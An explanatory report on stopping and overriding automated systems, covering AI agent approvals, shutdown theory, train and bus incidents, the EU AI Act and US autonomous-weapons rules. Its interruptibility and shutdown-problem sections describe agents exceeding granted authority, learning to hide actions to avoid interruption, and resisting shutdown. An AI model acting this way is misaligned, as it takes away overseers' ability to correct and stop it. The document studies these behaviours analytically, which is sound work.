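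The agent can also ask its operator for clarification. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that Claude did this more often than people interrupted it. But the bookkeeper's agent, like a robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one, would have no reason to ask.

Requiring users to approve every action may not provide much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all ten and another 20 for other reasons. A user who refused 30 at random would catch 0.3 of the dangerous ones on average. Both users would approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. Anthropic could find out by inserting harmless requests that look dangerous and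 counting how many of them users refuse. It already suspects a problem. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this the default on several of its plans, and reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures, but the result is plausible if users approve almost everything they review. The classifier can detect a command that wipes a disk, but it has no access to what the user learns elsewhere, such as in a phone call from a supplier, so the user still needs a way to interrupt the agent.

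Agents exceed their authority often enough to matter. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, agents in 19.2% of test runs acted outside the authority their users had granted. The rate in ordinary use may be quite different, and an agent that exceeds its authority does not always cause harm.

### How training can teach a system to avoid interruption

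Interruptions can also affect what a system learns. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives points called rewards and learns to choose the actions that earn more. If interruptions reduce its rewards, it may learn to avoid whatever leads to interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, the task its owner prefers. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though nobody intended the shutdowns as a punishment for going out.

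Their remedy changes what the robot records. If the robot records that it tried to carry a box and received no reward, it will lower its estimate for carrying boxes. To prevent this, the interruption replaces the robot's action with another, such as "return empty-handed". The robot then records a reward of zero for returning empty-handed, and its estimate for carrying a box stays at 1.

The robot still has to estimate the value of going outside, which depends on what it does once it is there. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, make this estimate differently. To keep the sums short, suppose that going outside earns nothing by itself and that each job ends when the robot comes back in.

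- Q-learning adds the value of the best action available outside. Carrying a box is worth 1 and returning empty-handed is worth 0, so going outside is worth 1. The interruptions change what the robot does, but not which action is best.
- Sarsa adds the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time this is the forced return, so going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, and the robot stays inside.
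- Safe-Sarsa, the modified version, adds the value of an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if an interruption forced it to do something else. Once the robot has learned to prefer carrying boxes, going outside is again worth 1.

Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the best behaviour while the robot follows a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy", so it learns the value of the behaviour the robot actually follows, including the interruptions.

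The result for Q-learning holds only in the limit of unlimited experience. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, and it could never learn the value of carrying a box in the rain if an interruption always prevented it. The proof therefore requires the robot to sometimes carry on after the operator has pressed the button, though less and less often. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the robot could ignore the button 10% of the time on its hundredth visit to a situation and 1% on its ten-thousandth. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when someone's sleeve is caught in the robot.

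A robot that has finished learning avoids this difficulty, because its owner can add a button that always works without affecting the robot's estimates. Many software agents are in this position, since their models do not change while they work. But a developer could bring the problem back by later training a new model on records of interrupted runs and counting each interruption as a failure. The new model might learn to make fewer mistakes, or it might learn to report less of what it is doing so that users have less reason to interrupt.

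Language models also commonly learn through policy-gradient methods, which adjust the system's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups these with Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change is sometimes enough. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every method of this type could be fixed easily.

Another drawback of Orseau and Armstrong's definition is that a safely interruptible system has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, because it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If an operator shuts an agent down at 2 am every night, it would be better for the agent to finish its current payment before then and start no more. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

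### Thornley's shutdown problem

Training of this kind prevents interruptions from distorting what a system learns. A more capable agent might work out that pressing a shutdown button would end its task. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

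The first theorem connects what an agent prefers with what it does. Suppose an agent that collects facts expects to find ten if it keeps running and four if it shuts down. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent could lower this to 20% by interfering, or raise it to 90%.

| Action | Chance of a press | Facts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
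| Try to prevent a press | 20% | 8.8 |
| Try to cause a press | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that wants more facts will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it expected to do better by shutting down, it would try to get the button pressed. The agent in this invented example maximises an average, but the theorem applies to any agent that meets six weaker conditions, such as having consistent preferences, thinking one step ahead and not caring for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button.

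An agent indifferent to being shut down would avoid this problem, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Suppose the agent can have a short run or a long one, with zero to five facts in each, and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes.

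The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to stay on. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to get 101 at the next step. If someone is due to press the button before that step, the same agent would give up the 50 facts to prevent the press. A developer therefore cannot rely on the sacrifice being large enough to deter the agent from interfering.

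A developer could train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or it might dislike tampering too weakly to resist an unusually good opportunity. A safe agent has to break one of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems show where to look for a solution. Thornley found no condition that a developer could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down.

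Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of a request. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found in the street and still prefer to drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep running may stop when ordered to because it treats the order as evidence that something is wrong, as the robot in the off-switch game does. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction about real systems, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, because a faulty one may misread or ignore the order. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to support claims about catastrophic cases.

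A later proposal builds on Thornley's work by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it has no reason to prolong a run by preventing a shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents learned to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents chose between the available run lengths at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

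Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that always chooses the long run gets 100, while one that chooses at random averages 50.5. The loss could be large for an agent that should recharge its battery or renew its access to finish a job. The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs and the agent can extend a run only by resisting them, since the training is supposed to remove that resistance.

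### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to respond to a stop. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct them, retrain them or shut them down. A model may disagree openly and decline work it considers seriously wrong, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage, or by copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when the model's own reasoning leads it to conclude that it should resist. This matters because that reasoning may itself be faulty, as it was in Carey's system.

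OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, deals more directly with agents. Under a version from September 2025, an agent should stop when it has finished the authorised work, when its time runs out or when the user withdraws permission, whichever comes first. It should also check that any other agents or processes it started have stopped. It should not try to influence or get round the shutdown, and its goals may not include preserving itself.

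The instruction to check for other processes addresses background jobs that an interruption can leave running. But these documents guide a model's training, and a model can fail to do what its developers intended. It may also lose track of a job it started hours earlier, much as Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction. The program that launches the jobs can keep its own list and end them all when the user presses stop, without relying on the model to identify them.

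## Who may give an override command, and what do the rules require?

A stop command is only as trustworthy as the system's method for deciding whose commands to accept. If anyone nearby can stop a machine immediately, a bystander can prevent an accident, but a vandal can also stop the machine. Requiring a password, a key or a colleague's agreement can guard against the vandal, but may also prevent the bystander from acting in an emergency.

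### The Polish trains

On the evening of 25 August 2023, somebody stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal without permission. The sender mixed the signals with the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. The railway restored traffic within hours and reported no danger to passengers.

The stop function was part of an old analogue radio system. Any train that received the signal braked automatically. The signal carried no proof of who had sent it, because a driver who sees a derailed wagon on the next track has a few seconds to stop trains whose numbers and drivers she does not know, and logging in would use up those seconds.

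The designers had also limited the system so that a false signal could stop a train but not start one or send it onto another track. An intruder could therefore only put trains into a state that is normally safe. But repeated stops across a region can do much more harm than stopping one train, especially in a country that carries military supplies to Ukraine by rail. Poland was already planning to replace the analogue radios with a digital network that identifies its users.

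### The Norwegian buses

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, examined the electronics of two electric buses in an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

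Authentication (proof of who sent a command) would have stopped the sender in Poland, but would not have helped Ruter, because Yutong was an authorised user of its own update system. Ruter's problem was that it had not decided whether the manufacturer should be able to stop a bus in service. Anyone who can change a machine's software can probably change what its stop button does, so a list of people with override authority is incomplete unless it includes everyone who can install an update.

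Ruter noted that removing the bus's SIM card would cut it off from the manufacturer. But this would also block remote repairs to faulty software, such as the update Waymo sent to its robotaxis after they passed school buses. A less drastic option would be to have the bus install updates only when it is parked and the owner has approved them. The manufacturer could still correct faults but could not stop a moving bus by itself.

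### What each protection prevents

Designers can choose among several protections, and nearly all of them can block a genuine command.

| Protection | What it prevents | How it can block a genuine command |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Commands from strangers | The sender has no valid key |
| Two-step confirmation | Slips, such as a cord touching a space bar | The operator runs out of time or misses the second step |
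| Two-person rule | One person's mistake or malice | The second person is out of reach |
| Separate channel | A fault or intruder on the ordinary link that also disables the override | The channel has failed unnoticed because nobody uses it |
| Log | Nothing at the time, but it shows later who did what | The machine waits for a log server that is offline |

Authentication usually relies on a secret key. The sender's equipment uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and attaches it. The machine repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder could still record a genuine stop command and send it again, so the message should also contain a time or a running number so that the machine can reject old copies. However, a machine whose clock is wrong may reject a genuine command.

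A two-person rule makes misuse much less likely but the command less available. Suppose each authorised person is reachable in time in 95% of emergencies and has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the command, and that these chances are independent. Requiring two people then reduces the chance of misuse to one in a million, but both can be reached in time in only about 90% of emergencies.

| Who has to agree | Command unavailable in an emergency | Chance of misuse |
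|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two people | 0.25% | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two people | 9.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

If any two of three people can give the command, it is more likely to be available when needed than with a single operator, and misuse stays very rare. This assumes that the three act independently, an assumption that is weakest for misuse because one convincing false message could deceive them all. Getting two people to agree also takes time, so the rule is better suited to destroying a missile coasting through space than a rocket seconds from a coastline.

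A log protects against misuse only if the people it records cannot edit it. It should therefore be kept on a server they do not control, and each entry should include the sender, the time, the command and the machine's response. If the server is offline, the machine should still carry out a stop command and store the record until the connection returns.

### Why a stop needs less protection than destruction

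Let A be the number of false commands a year, D the harm each does, N the number of genuine emergencies a year and H the harm if the command fails in one of them. A protection that blocks a share b of the false commands and a share f of the genuine ones is worthwhile when bAD is greater than fNH. The table uses invented figures for a protection that blocks 90% of false commands and 1% of genuine ones.

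| Command | A | D | N | H | Harm prevented, bAD | Harm added, fNH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a train | 10 | 1 | 20 | 500 | 9 | 100 |
| Destroy a rocket | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 450 | 20 |

On these figures, the protection is worthwhile for the rocket's destruct command but makes the train's stop command worse. A false stop delays passengers, while a genuine stop command that fails may lead to a collision. For the rocket, false commands and genuine emergencies are both rare, but a false command destroys something valuable.

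For trains, the protection becomes worth adding if attackers raise the number of false stops from ten a year to 200, because it then prevents 180 points of harm. An open stop signal may therefore have been a sensible choice for decades, until somebody wanted to disrupt the railway. Even with ten false stops a year, authentication would be worthwhile if it worked automatically and blocked only one genuine command in 10,000, since it would add only 1 point of harm. Designers should therefore look first for protections that require no action from the person in the emergency.

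They can also make a machine easy to stop and hard to restart. A railway could let any radio stop the trains nearby but require an authenticated message from a signaller to release them. An attacker could still hold the trains by repeating the stop signal, but could not cause a collision by sending a false "all clear". This approach works only if stopping is safe. A false order to stop a humanoid robot halfway down a staircase, or to land a drone above a road, may do as much harm as a false order to continue.

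### When authorised people disagree

Several parties may have a legitimate claim to control the same machine. Suppose a drone is making a delivery near a warehouse fire. The fire service wants the airspace clear. The manufacturer has found a battery fault and orders every drone of that model to land immediately. The operator can tell from the drone's position that it is above a crowd watching the fire, and the owner wants the delivery finished.

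If the manufacturer's order automatically came first, the drone would land on the crowd. Ranking the parties by seniority alone ignores who has the relevant information, so it is better to let each party make the decisions its information supports.

| Party | What it usually knows best | What it should be able to order | What it should not be able to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Dangers at the scene | Stop, leave or stay out of the area | Anything outside the area |
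| Operator | The state and surroundings of this machine | Any of the five override commands, and the safest way to carry out other parties' orders | Entry into an area that the emergency services have closed |
| Manufacturer | Faults common to a model | No further departures until the fault is repaired | A stop or landing during a trip without the operator's agreement |
| Owner | The purpose and value of the task | Cancel or change the task | Release from a safety stop |

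In the example, the fire service decides that the drone must leave, and the operator chooses a route away from the crowd. The manufacturer's order keeps the drone on the ground after it lands, and the owner's delivery comes last. California's rules for driverless cars have a similar order of priority, since company staff must be able to immobilise or move a car as an emergency responder directs.

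If there is no time to settle a disagreement, an order to stop should take precedence over an order to continue wherever stopping is safe. Only whoever ordered the stop, or somebody responsible for the same danger, should be able to release the machine. Otherwise, an owner in a hurry could cancel a stop ordered by a firefighter who has seen a gas leak.

If emergency services can give override commands, impostors could pose as them. To verify a request, a company can call the fire service back on a number it already holds, which might take half a minute. The company could stop a car before checking, but it should check before unlocking the car's controls.

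### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with overrides in Article 14. The article covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants and some systems in critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

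- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

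The last item requires the system to halt safely, so a switch that only cuts the power is not enough. But Article 14 sets no maximum time for the system to stop or for the person to react, and the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for argument about which systems need which measures. The article also doesn't require protection against the opposite of automation bias. A company could satisfy every item on the list while its managers, like those in the hiring study, override useful recommendations and get worse results.

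Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the job.

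These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms.

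Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars or civil drones, which have their own EU safety laws. The Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take its oversight requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. It excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on overriding weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur",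 even if the weapon has failed.

All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. They also need clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, and protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. The directive leaves designers to decide how to balance operator control against this protection for each weapon.

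Under the rule on ending engagements, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had a similar rule but mentioned only the time limit.

The two versions differ more on lost communications.

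| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected | No separate rule, but degraded communications and jamming count among the causes of failures that designers must minimise |
| Supervised weapons exempt from special senior review | Those that defend crewed bases and platforms against sudden or massed attacks | Also those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
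| Waiver of the senior review in urgent cases | Could not cover the legal review | Has no such exception, though another paragraph still requires a legal review |

The change on communications matters less than it first appears. The old text prohibited semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. Under the 2023 definition, a drone that did this would no longer be semi-autonomous. If its designers intended this behaviour, the drone would generally need review and approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

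Neither version requires a weapon to break off an attack solely because its link has failed. A drone that loses contact 20 seconds before it hits a selected truck is still within its time and area limits, so the rule on ending engagements would not apply, even if the operator then saw that the truck was an ambulance. A commander who wants to preserve the chance of a late veto has to set a stricter limit in advance, such as requiring the drone to abort if it loses contact before the final few seconds.

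The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, mines and cyber capabilities, and it binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The organisation also asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

In mid-2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That period ended by October, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced.

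Congress has also been considering rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill, completed on 10 June 2026, would require weapons to include methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The military would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which would help show how often operators need to intervene. In the same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on design and safety requirements for these weapons.

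The committee's draft would rely on DOT&E, the testing office that reported the Fire Scout's space-bar fault, to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without realistic tests, an abort function could comply with the law but still fail in combat.

### Does a power to abort amount to human control?

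US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon also does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States explained that the standard is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment before the attack by choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target, and may not need a veto.

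That earlier judgment can become outdated. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers a single tank the swarm finds among the trees. An operator with a working link and enough time could look at the tank and decide again whether to attack.

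China has given more weight to the power to abort. Its papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons described "unacceptable" weapons by a set of characteristics, one of which is that they cannot be terminated once they have started. A weapon with an abort button would appear to fall outside that description, even if the operator had very little time to press it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, considers the power to abort an attack necessary but not sufficient. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of attacks, and supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The limits on attacks would still protect civilians if the operator were distracted or out of contact.

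The roboticist Noel Sharkey considers it unacceptable for a machine to select a target and give a person only a limited time to veto the attack. He argues that a short deadline encourages automation bias and leaves no room for doubt or deliberation. This arrangement is one level below full autonomy on his five-level scale of weapons control, which runs from a person who chooses the target and starts the attack to a machine that does both without human involvement. He accepts a system in which the machine selects the target and a person has to approve it, provided that the person has the time and information to examine the target properly.

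The operator's silence means opposite things under the two arrangements. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which five are mistakes, and the operator has time to examine only 40, chosen at random. She judges all 40 correctly, and on average they include two of the mistakes.

| Rule | Mistaken targets attacked | Correct targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unless she vetoes | 3 of 5 | 95 of 95 |
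| Attack only if she approves | 0 of 5 | 38 of 95 |

Under the veto rule, the system attacks all 60 targets that she has no time to examine. The approval rule prevents this but loses 57 correct targets, so commanders will be tempted to press her to work faster. If she starts approving targets without examining them, the results are the same as if she had a veto and never used it. The approval rule therefore protects people only if the system waits for a real examination. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar concerns from a September hearing in Washington.

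The strongest case for giving operators only a short time to veto an attack is defence against a salvo of missiles, when waiting for approval could kill the people the weapon protects. The US directive exempts such defensive weapons from its special senior review only if operators supervise them and they engage equipment, not people. Humans control these weapons mainly by deciding when to switch on automatic fire and by limiting what the weapons may attack. The veto adds little if the operator has only seconds to use it and sees only the weapon's own classification of the target. Even a minute was not enough for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

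Under the directive's definition of supervision, the operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If a weapon strikes five seconds after it selects a target and its operator needs 15 seconds to recognise a mistake, the operator cannot stop the strike in time, and the weapon should not qualify as supervised. The directive sets no minimum time, so testers would have to measure how long real operators take.

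Countries have been slow to agree on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a growing number of states and organisations that want to regulate or ban them on ethical grounds, and Human Rights Watch has called for a treaty that does both. The United Nations had aimed for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security attributes the lack of one partly to disagreement over which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons.

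The same weapon can be set to wait for an operator's approval or to fire automatically, so a definition based on hardware would miss part of the problem. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. If a change of settings can remove that decision, whoever controls the settings has more power over the weapon than the operator. Switching from approval to automatic fire should therefore require at least as much authentication as an order to attack, and the operator's display should show clearly which rule is in force.
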